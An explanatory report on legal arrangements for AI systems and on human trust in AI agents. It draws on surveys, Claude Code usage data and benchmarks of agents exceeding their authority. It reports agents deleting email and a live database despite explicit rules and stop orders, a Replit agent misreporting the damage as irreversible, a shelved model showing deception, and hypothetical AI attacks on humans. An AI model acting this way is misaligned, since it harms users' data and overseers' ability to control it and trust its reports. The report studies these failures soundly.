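Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer cure, but not a treaty between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. Each ordinary bargain would leave both sides better off, and a side that attacked would forfeit all future ones. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it.

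This is the logic of the repeated games described earlier, except that a player who betrays a partner in the laboratory loses the partner's cooperation but doesn't take over the partner's assets. Suppose an AI earns 10 a year by trading with humans. If it attacked and won, it would earn 3 a year on its own plus whatever it could make from the resources it had seized. Peace is better for it only if those resources would bring in less than 7 a year.

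Salib and Goldstein argue that humans would have something to sell for longer than many people expect. Even an AI that was better at every task might pay humans to do the less valuable ones, because its own time would be worth more on other tasks. Both sides could therefore gain from trade, but peace requires those gains to exceed what the AI could get by force, and comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that they would.

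Another difficulty is that nobody knows what such an AI would want. Contracts partly avoid the problem, since an AI with property can decide for itself what to buy. But the calculation still depends on the AI caring about future trade. It might not care if it is due for replacement, or if it has a goal it could achieve only once and soon.

Rights could also help a hostile AI prepare, since it might behave well only until it had enough resources to stop cooperating. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers this objection to "A-corps", legal entities through which AI agents would hold assets. The paper argues that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that it is better if courts can see and confiscate them. A-corps that profit from trade would also have a reason to help stop a rogue AI. This is persuasive for resources that stay on record, but less so if an AI can move them faster than a court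 can act.

*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes giving an AI inalienable ownership of its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behaviour) and of the computing resources it needs to exist. The paper argues that the AI would stay loyal because there will be many separate AI systems in different jurisdictions, which would check one another. That works only if the systems don't share the same flaws or cooperate against humans. Mistakes would also be harder to undo under inalienable rights than under ordinary contracts.

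The remaining weak point is that humans may break their promises. An AI that hands over a cancer cure before it receives the promised computing power is a first mover, and the humans who owe it are like Karpus and colleagues' second movers, most of whom kept everything. Anwar and Georgalos's participants were more encouraging. They nearly always kept their promises to cooperate with the AI, although they also stood to lose future rounds by breaking them. A right to sue is meant to protect AI systems without relying on such goodwill, but a legislature that grants this right can also repeal it, and is most likely to want to when the debts to AI systems have become large.

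Humans could try to earn a reputation for keeping promises by starting with small ones. For instance, they could promise current AI systems small sums to spend on goals the systems choose, and publish whether they paid each time. Later systems could then learn this record from their training data. But developers choose that data, so the systems might have little reason to trust the record.

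## What people say they would delegate and what usage records show

Few people say they would let an AI system act alone, especially with their money. But many programmers who already use AI agents have stopped approving actions one at a time. Surveys and usage records differ partly because they cover different people doing different work. People are also less careful when an agent asks for permission than they say they are.

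### Stated willingness

*AI Consumer Research* (2026), a survey commissioned by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), comes close to the firm owner's choice between levels of autonomy. Each of the 5,026 UK bank customers surveyed read about one financial job that an AI could do in three ways: make recommendations, act after asking permission each time, or act alone on goals set in advance. The table shows how many would definitely or probably use each version.

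| Job | Recommends | Acts with permission | Acts alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| All | 36% | 30% | 20% |

Respondents' willingness to use the AI fell by 6 points when it went from making recommendations to acting with permission, and by another 10 when it could act without asking. Moving money was the least popular task, mostly because respondents didn't want an AI involved at all. The number who would let the AI move money alone was two-thirds of the number who would take its recommendations, compared with about half for insurance. The survey may exaggerate the decline, since everyone saw the versions in order of increasing autonomy, which could easily have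 suggested that their willingness was expected to fall.

Respondents also seemed to weigh benefits differently as autonomy increased. Saving time best predicted willingness to use an AI that only recommends, but it ranked seventh of eight benefits for an AI that acts alone. Reducing mistakes rose from seventh to second. The differences in predictive weight were modest, but they suggest that people think more about what could go wrong once the AI can act without them.

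Only 40% of respondents knew that they would have no formal recourse if investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool went wrong. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 41% believed in at least one protection that doesn't exist, about twice the share among all respondents. Someone who wrongly expects an ombudsman to recover their loss will set their threshold for delegating too low.

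How willing Americans say they are to delegate decisions to AI depends greatly on how surveys ask. In June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 adults what they would let AI do without human oversight, and 25% said they would definitely or probably let it decide whether they got a mortgage or loan. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), a survey of 5,154 adults, fewer than 10% would let AI make the final decision on a loan. Rutgers also let respondents say that AI should only assist, which probably attracted people who would otherwise have said yes.

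People can want a human involved for reasons other than distrust. In March, 81% of respondents told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they would want both an AI and a human to read their medical scans, even if the AI had proved more accurate. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone. Quinnipiac's analyst attributes this to a lack of trust, but a less accurate human reader can still catch some of the AI's mistakes, so wanting both may simply be sensible.

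People who use AI more are more willing to delegate to it. YouGov found that 52% of daily users would let it negotiate the price of a major purchase, compared with 8% of people who never use it. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may use it more. Frequent users don't seem to be much better informed. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but on average they correctly judged only 49% of a set of statements about AI, compared with 48% for all respondents.

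General attitudes are a poor guide to what people will do. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to the Pew Research Center. Yet the share who interact with AI at least several times a day also rose, from 22% in February 2024 to 36% two years later. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked what AI brings to mind, almost nobody mentioned agents, so most people who answer questions about delegating to agents are probably imagining a product they have never used.

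### Company polls

Polls from companies are weaker evidence, because the sponsor may have something to sell and the headline depends on how it groups the answers. Censuswide ran two polls of 2,000 UK adults with seemingly opposite results. In one, 84% would give AI agents at most moderate access to their lives, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026). The article names no sponsor but quotes a partner at the law firm Punter Southall on who would be liable for an agent's actions. In the other, almost half of shoppers were ready for AI to complete a purchase, according to The Independent, whose report included comments from the payments company Adyen.

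The two results are compatible, since someone who lets an agent buy shoes could easily be among the 84%. Only 34% in the first poll would give an agent no control, so about two-thirds would give it some. The most popular arrangement, which 27% chose, was for the agent to prepare an action and wait for approval. Another 23% would let it handle routine tasks alone and ask about important ones.

In a poll by the consulting firm EY (2026), 10% of respondents said they had used an AI agent to buy something, and 11% said they let AI refill shopping carts or manage banking tasks. Refilling a cart is much less risky than managing a bank account, so the combined figure is weak evidence of how many people trust AI with banking.

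Businesses may have become more cautious in the summer of 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. The surveys asked whether firms let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone, without human review. Among firms that use autonomous agents, the share already doing this or building towards it within a year fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share planning to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

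The August survey had only 140 respondents, and each survey drew a separate, self-selected group of readers and panel members. August's group included more people with the final say on buying AI products, but the share who allowed or planned to allow such changes fell among them too, from 88% to 61%. The 56% combines 32% who already allowed such changes with 24% who planned to, so the overall share could have fallen because firms changed their plans, even if none withdrew permission.

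These firms had reason to doubt their tests. In the past year, 61% of those that test AI systems before deployment had at least one system pass the tests and then cause a failure that affected customers. A human reviewer helps only if the reviewer catches what the tests missed, and the records of individual programmers give reason to doubt that reviewers do.

### Autonomy in Claude Code

The most detailed records come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Anthropic attributes the gradual rise to steadily growing trust.

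Some of the rise could come from which users stay. Suppose 20 of 100 new users approve everything automatically and 80 don't. If all 20 stay but 50 of the others quit, 40% of the remaining users approve everything automatically, even though nobody has changed their behaviour. The data covered people who had signed up within the previous five months, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These users were probably unlike typical beginners from the start.

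Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This fits the figures, but most interruptions don't seem to be about danger. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. To prevent harm, a user also has to interrupt before the harmful action, which is difficult without knowing what the agent will do next.

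People keep more control over what the agent does than over how it does it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a classifier to judge who had made each decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about carrying out the plan. Users with more expertise in the task delegated more with each instruction. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions on average and a novice's to about five, perhaps because experts can describe a longer piece of work precisely enough for the agent to do it alone.

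Programmers can test code and usually restore an earlier version, so their habits may not carry over to payments. Anthropic's records of businesses that build their own agents on its models include other uses, though software still accounted for nearly half of the activity. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats the 73% figure as an upper bound because its classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

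### Capability and the autonomy people grant

Anthropic argues that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". One piece of evidence is how long Claude Code works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. But only one turn in 1,000 was that long, and the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

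Anthropic compares these runs with estimates by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, at nearly five hours. Horizons have kept growing since. In METR's original data they doubled every four months, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimates in November with tasks that would take people far longer.

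Anthropic warns against comparing the 45 minutes directly with the five hours, because the 45 minutes is how long the agent ran and the five hours is how long a person would take. The difference between them therefore doesn't measure unused capability. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in half an hour, so a 45-minute run could involve more than five hours of human work. METR's tests also have no real consequences and nobody to interrupt the agent or answer its questions.

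The other problem is that a time horizon describes tasks the model fails half the time, and whether that is good enough depends on the threshold. Suppose an agent attempts a programming task that would save its user $500 worth of time, and a failure would waste $50 worth before the user discards the work. The threshold probability is 50/550, or about 0.09, so a 50% success rate is more than enough. For the invoices, with $90 at stake, the threshold was 0.95, so the owner would need to know the longest task the agent gets right 95% of the time.

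METR doesn't publish horizons at very high success rates. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend, but they must start from a much lower level. The 50% figures are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

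Data from other AI companies suggest that the overhang is smaller than the benchmarks imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates partly from other benchmark scores, so the exact ratios depend on how those scores were converted. METR also finds that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole than when it scores the work with an automatic test.

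Success also varies by the kind of work. Newsroom America reported that METR staff asked models to design new tests for AI systems and judged none of the results useful. On that evidence, a user who let an agent code for a day but gave it no say in what to build would not be trusting it too little.

Anthropic's records of its own staff's usage are a better argument for the overhang. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The models and the product were also improving during that time, and the figures can't show what would have happened if the staff had intervened even less.

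### Whether people read what they approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task. As explained earlier, the high approval rate for single actions does not by itself prove that users are careless.

The earlier condition for checking, which weighs the effort of a check against the losses it is likely to prevent, helps explain the difference. A plan is in ordinary language, so users can spot errors in it more easily, and one decision covers many actions. The agent is also more likely to have misunderstood the task than to propose a disastrous command. Users may have rejected some plans because they changed their minds rather than because the plan was wrong, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes.

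Many users have reduced the number of approval prompts they see. A quarter of interactive sessions began with nearly all of these prompts switched off. As of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

Some programmers admit that they don't read agents' permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything "kind of defeats the point of being faster", because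 there was something to click every ten seconds.

Participants also said they take more care when the stakes are higher, which is consistent with the condition for checking. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. 62% said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrator access. Salerno and colleagues recruited partly through professional contacts and social media. They also relied on self-reports, so they could not tell whether people who say they read carefully would notice a dangerous request.

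Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission requests by having 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a study environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked the same commands 89% of the time. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the likely cause, although testers who clicked quickly may also have reached 50 requests more often.

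These figures can be used as values of q, the share of bad outcomes that a check catches. Suppose a dangerous command would cost a programmer $500 worth of work, and reading a request takes five seconds, worth 10 cents. If reading catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, it is worth the time when more than about one command in 680 is dangerous. If it catches 5%, more than one in 250 must be dangerous. A check that catches 89% would be worth 10 cents even if only one command in 4,450 were dangerous, and the automatic check takes hardly any of the user's time.

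The testers' figure reflects how carefully people actually read commands. A programmer who read every command slowly would presumably catch more but take longer. The testers also had less reason to read carefully than a programmer working on their own project. A bad command would not have harmed them, so by the same condition, checking was worthwhile only for the sake of doing the job well. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The experiment is strong evidence that people approve dangerous commands when approving is routine, but someone guarding their own work might catch more than 13.6% of them.

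In this experiment, keeping the human as a second check would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers refused just six commands that the automatic check had allowed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the automatic check missed 17%. It says the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

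Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had a model rate the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

That comparison is much weaker than the experiment because it leaves out sessions that the safety system did not flag. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, five of them seriously harmful. If the system flagged 80 manual sessions and 200 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions that were seriously harmful would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.5% in auto mode, even though the modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky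 work. Anthropic published these results to justify changing the default, and it benefits when people leave its agents running for longer. An independent replication of its experiment would be worthwhile.

### What a default reveals

Before auto mode became the default in August 2026, Claude Code users had to change a setting to get fewer approval requests. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on several plans. Users who have chosen a different default can keep it.

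The new default changes what the usage records show about trust. Suppose 40% of users want auto mode, 20% want to approve each action, and 40% never change a setting. Switching the default from manual approval to auto mode would raise auto mode use from 40% to 80% without anyone trusting the agent more. The rise from 20% to over 40% in Anthropic's February figures is informative because those users had to opt out of manual approval. An equally large rise after August would be much weaker evidence of growing trust.

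The old default had the opposite effect. Some people who approved every action probably never considered an alternative, so their behaviour made users look more cautious than they were. A new user may also treat a default as advice, reasonably assuming that the developer has chosen the safest sensible setting. Relying on that advice means trusting the developer as well as the agent. The firm's owner would have to judge whether a default tested on programming also suits payments.

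### Why words and deeds differ

Comparing the FCA's bank customers with Claude Code's programmers can't show whether individuals act as they say they will. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) describes an experiment that recorded both the rules set by people outside the software industry and what those people then approved.

The 113 American participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. The third group first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each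 of four kinds of action.

Participants who wrote rules chose "ask" 81% of the time, but when the agent then asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time. Overall, they stopped about 40% of these actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything and 54% in the group with the AI filter. The rule-writers felt about as much in control as the other participants.

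People who chose "never" for private data didn't see those requests, so part of the difference could arise because the remaining participants were more relaxed about privacy. That can't explain much of the spending result, because 31 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask" for spending. Of those 31, 61% approved an unrequested $12 travel insurance policy, compared with 35% of the people who decided on every action. Writing a rule may have made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also added participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

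Approving an unrequested action isn't always a mistake, since some people will want the travel insurance. The tasks also involved no real money or messages, so participants had less reason to refuse. But the result is consistent with the low refusal rate among Anthropic's testers, and it comes from a researcher without vendor sponsorship and from tasks unrelated to programming.

Choosing "ask" in a survey or a settings menu takes no effort and keeps the user in control. Later, though, each request interrupts whatever the user is doing, and refusing one means working out what to do instead. People setting a rule probably also imagine a harmful action, while most of the requests they later see look harmless. In the trust game, people also seem to set stricter conditions in advance than they apply to a particular partner.

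People can also delegate less than they say they would. In the FCA's survey, 13% of respondents said they would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, but only about 2% were already giving one ongoing access to their data, accounts or software for everyday financial tasks. Some who were willing may have lacked a suitable product or found it too much trouble to set up. Whether people delegate more or less than they say seems to depend on which choice takes effort. Fewer people grant access than say they would when it takes several steps, and people approve more than their stated rules suggest when one click lets an agent continue.

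Requiring the agent to ask first may therefore give the firm's owner little protection against a forged invoice. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they applied to, while participants approved 133 of the 199 covered by "ask" rules. An owner who never wants the agent to change a supplier's bank details would do better to forbid it than to rely on refusing when asked.

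## How agents behave with the autonomy they are given

Whether people trust agents too much or too little also depends on how the agents behave. The best measurements so far cover whether agents keep to what their users have authorised, which is one part of trustworthiness.

### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 286 tasks in ten areas, including finance, travel and office work. For each task, a "contract" defines the agent's authority by setting out the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions it does not authorise. An agent oversteps if it takes any of those unauthorised actions, even if no harm follows. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also posts sensitive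 code on the forum from the user's account.

The researchers started from 44 documented cases in which a real agent overstepped its authority, and created the other 242 tasks by varying them. Each task put some pressure on the agent, such as a vague instruction, a forbidden shortcut, or a message containing malicious instructions. The test environment did not block the forbidden action, but the agent could always complete the task without it. The agent could also consult a simulated user, who refused any unauthorised proposal.

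Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The runs covered all 24 combinations of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent frameworks (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working).

| Model | Runs that overstepped | Lowest and highest combination | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 10.5% to 19.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 15.7% to 21.7% | 95.1% |
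| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 16.8% to 21.3% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 19.2% to 26.6% | 94.8% |

GLM 5.3 completed about as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol but overstepped 50% more often. Across the 24 combinations, task completion and overstepping were uncorrelated, so an owner who judges an agent only by its finished work will learn little about whether it keeps to its instructions. More reasoning did not reduce overstepping overall. It lowered the rate by about three percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and raised it by about three for Claude Sonnet 5.

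In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when a malicious message urged them to (17.6%). An owner who worries only about malicious messages would therefore miss the more common problem.

The 19.2% is not an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had already gone wrong. The rate in routine work is probably lower. On the other hand, they counted only the actions on their lists and stopped each run after about five minutes, and a longer job gives an agent more chances to overstep.

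Other benchmarks show how much the choice of tasks matters. *SNARE* (2026) reports a nearly identical rate of overstepping, 19.51%, on harmless programming requests, but the match is probably a coincidence because *SNARE* searches for scenarios that elicit overstepping. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark of programming agents, reports an average of 10.8%.

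Overstepping also seems to depend more on the task than on luck. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of their tasks three times with every combination. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, 47% of these sets of three would contain at least one overstep. The actual figure was 24%, so the same agent tends to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. An owner can therefore learn quite a lot about one kind of task from a few trial runs, but much less about other kinds.

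### Clearer instructions and earlier questions

Qu and colleagues tested whether different instructions reduce overstepping, which Zhang and colleagues did not. They gave Claude Code two versions of each of 76 harmless programming requests, identical except that one spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. Spelling it out reduced overstepping from 17.1% to zero with one model, from 21.1% to 3.9% with another, and from 15.8% to 3.9% with a third.

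That is probably close to the largest effect an explicit limit can have. When the researchers also varied the wording, the files and other features of the tasks, the effect for the first model shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

Who states the limit also matters. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as a requirement for someone's approval. The models broke rules that they found in workplace documents more often than the same rules stated by the user. They had usually read the rule before breaking it, and in most of the runs examined they had written it down. Pressing them to keep working until the task was complete led to more violations. If the firm's handbook requires a second signature on payments above $5,000, the owner should repeat that rule in the agent's instructions.

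Agents that ask questions overstep less. In Zhang and colleagues' test, agents overstepped 14.0% of the time when they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when they didn't. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked something, it asked only after the first overstep. When an agent asked while it was still within its authority, it later overstepped in only 99 of 2,034 runs, or about 5%.

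The 5% figure somewhat overstates the benefit of asking, because an agent that has stayed within its authority long enough to ask has already avoided the early mistakes. The simulated user also never approved anything unauthorised, but real users do. In Yan's experiment, people who had chosen to be asked approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

Qu and colleagues found that the framework mattered even more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, which they tested with its permission checks off, and in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing. But when Zhang and colleagues tested OpenHands, agents overstepped almost as often (18.1%) as in the other two frameworks (19.6% and 19.7%). The tasks and settings differed between the two studies, so it is hard to say why the advantage disappeared. A framework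 that did well in one test may not be as safe with an owner's invoices.

### One rate and two decisions

Suppose the owner treats 19.2% as the chance of a bad outcome. This is crude, because some oversteps are harmless and an agent can fail without overstepping, but it shows how much depends on the task.

The owner is considering the agent for two jobs, filing invoices in folders and paying suppliers. As before, a good outcome is worth $15 and doing the job by hand is worth $10. A filing mistake takes $2 worth of time to undo, which leaves the owner with $8. Money paid by mistake can't be recovered, and a payment mistake leaves the owner with −$90. By the threshold formula, the agent must succeed at least 29% of the time at filing and 95% of the time at payments. Its success rate of 80.8% is well above the threshold for filing but well below the one for payments.

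| Overstepping rate | Average from delegating filing | Average from delegating payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10.5% (lowest combination) | $14.27 | $3.98 |
| 19.2% (all runs) | $13.66 | −$5.16 |
| 26.6% (highest combination) | $13.14 | −$12.93 |

Filing is worth delegating even with the worst combination. When 19.2% of outcomes are bad, there are 4.2 good outcomes for each bad one, so delegating is worthwhile as long as a bad outcome loses less than 4.2 times what a good one gains, which is about $21 here. The best combination would raise that limit to $43, but a bad payment loses $100, so payments are still better made by hand.

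The calculation uses the same rate for both jobs, which would be unfair to agents that take more care when the stakes are high, but there is little sign that agents do this. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped 17.9% of the time when overstepping would do direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when harm would follow.

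An owner can sometimes make a costly action reversible. Suppose the bank holds each payment for a day, and cancelling a bad one costs the owner $2 worth of time. Delegating payments then becomes worthwhile if the owner catches at least 81% of the bad ones within the day, not counting the time spent checking. That is demanding, given that the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

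### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, asked the agent OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. According to her posts, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), she told it "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting mail anyway. Over about three minutes, she sent it several messages from her phone, including "Stop don't do anything", but it carried on until she ran to the computer and stopped it. By then it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

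Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it behaved well for weeks. Her explanation is that her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which an agent condenses the earlier part of its work to free up memory, and that her instruction was lost in the process. If so, this was a failure of ability rather than intent, and the agent may still have been good at judging which emails were unimportant.

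As with the stationery bills, the trial did not test the skill that mattered, because the inbox was too small to show whether the agent would retain the rule after reading thousands of messages.

Yue published the exchange and called it a "rookie mistake", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026). She also looked for other causes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had already deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one.

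### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was testing a Replit agent that builds software from plain-language descriptions. The agent could run commands on his live database. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and had told the agent to always show him proposed changes first. According to Fortune (2025), the agent nevertheless deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

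Replit's agent then told Lemkin that the deletion could not be undone. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, the loss would have become permanent. Some accounts still describe it as permanent, including the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). Whether an action is reversible thus depends partly on whether the owner knows how to reverse it, and the agent that made the mistake is a poor source of advice about that.

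*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies such failures, and both cases fit its category of "unfollowed constraints", in which an agent doesn't follow a rule set before it started. The causes may differ, though. Yue's agent seems to have lost the rule, while the reason for the Replit deletion is less clear. The Replit agent said it had panicked after some database queries came back empty, but a language model can write a plausible confession without access to what caused its behaviour. Yue's agent told her that it remembered her rule and had violated it, which contradicts her explanation that the rule was lost. But she had just restated the rule in her question, so the answer is weak evidence that the agent still had the rule when it acted.

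Lemkin first wrote that he would "never trust" Replit again, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Within days he was calmer, telling Fortune that the experience had been a useful step and that next time he would challenge what the agent told him about the database. SFist (2025) reported that Replit offered him a refund and began separating development databases from live ones. The company also improved its tools for undoing changes and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

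Separating the databases is the most convincing of these changes because, like the invoice agent's separate bank account, it limits the damage even if the agent ignores its instructions. A backup protects the owner only if the agent can't reach it. In 2026, according to Qu and colleagues, an agent in the programming tool Cursor erased the live database of the company PocketOS and its backup, which was stored in the same place.

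### What such cases can establish

These cases show that an agent can break an explicit rule, keep going when told to stop, and misreport the damage. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many similar jobs went well. If ten people lost their email this way, the news stories would look the same whether 1,000 people had given an agent that job (a rate of one in 100) or a million had (one in 100,000).

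Publicized incidents are also an uneven sample. Yue's mishap got attention partly because her job is to keep AI systems under control, and a deleted database draws more interest than a misfiled invoice. This makes dramatic failures seem more common than they are. Minor oversteps seem rarer than they are, since the user may never notice them. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 37% of the runs in which the agent overstepped were on tasks where doing so caused no direct harm.

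Cases are more useful for deciding what to test. After reading about Yue, an owner could give the agent a year's invoices at once and check whether it still waits for approval at the end.

### A new model that did worse

An agent's successor may be less trustworthy than the agent it replaces. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. The model would have powered ChatGPT and the programming agent Codex, doing more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

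Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model the company shelved showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which covered staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The agent in the Replit case failed in both of these ways.

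OpenAI's decision to give up a planned release gives users some reason to trust it. But it also means that users see only the models that pass developers' tests. How well released models behave depends partly on how well those tests detect bad ones, which a user can't judge from an agent's record. The tests are also limited by the situations they include. When the UK AI Security Institute gave agents access to the live internet, the agents went beyond what the testers had intended in a small share of runs, and Scientific American reports that one model took most of the actions involved.

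### What agents have been unable to do

Agents may also have a good record because they weren't capable of doing much harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (aims that conflict with what people want) in its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

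Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. This arrangement would be more likely to soften criticism than exaggerate it, so the reviewers' doubts deserve some weight.

A good record is weak evidence of good aims if the agent could rarely have succeeded at doing harm. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent would try to divert money if it saw an opportunity. The agent's abilities are so limited that only one attempt in 50 would succeed, and a failed attempt would look like an ordinary error. If no money disappears at the first opportunity, the chance that the agent has bad aims falls only from 50% to 49.5%. The risk of a loss at the next opportunity is about 1%. If an upgrade then lets half of all attempts succeed, that risk rises to about 25%, even though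 the agent's aims are the same and no money has disappeared.

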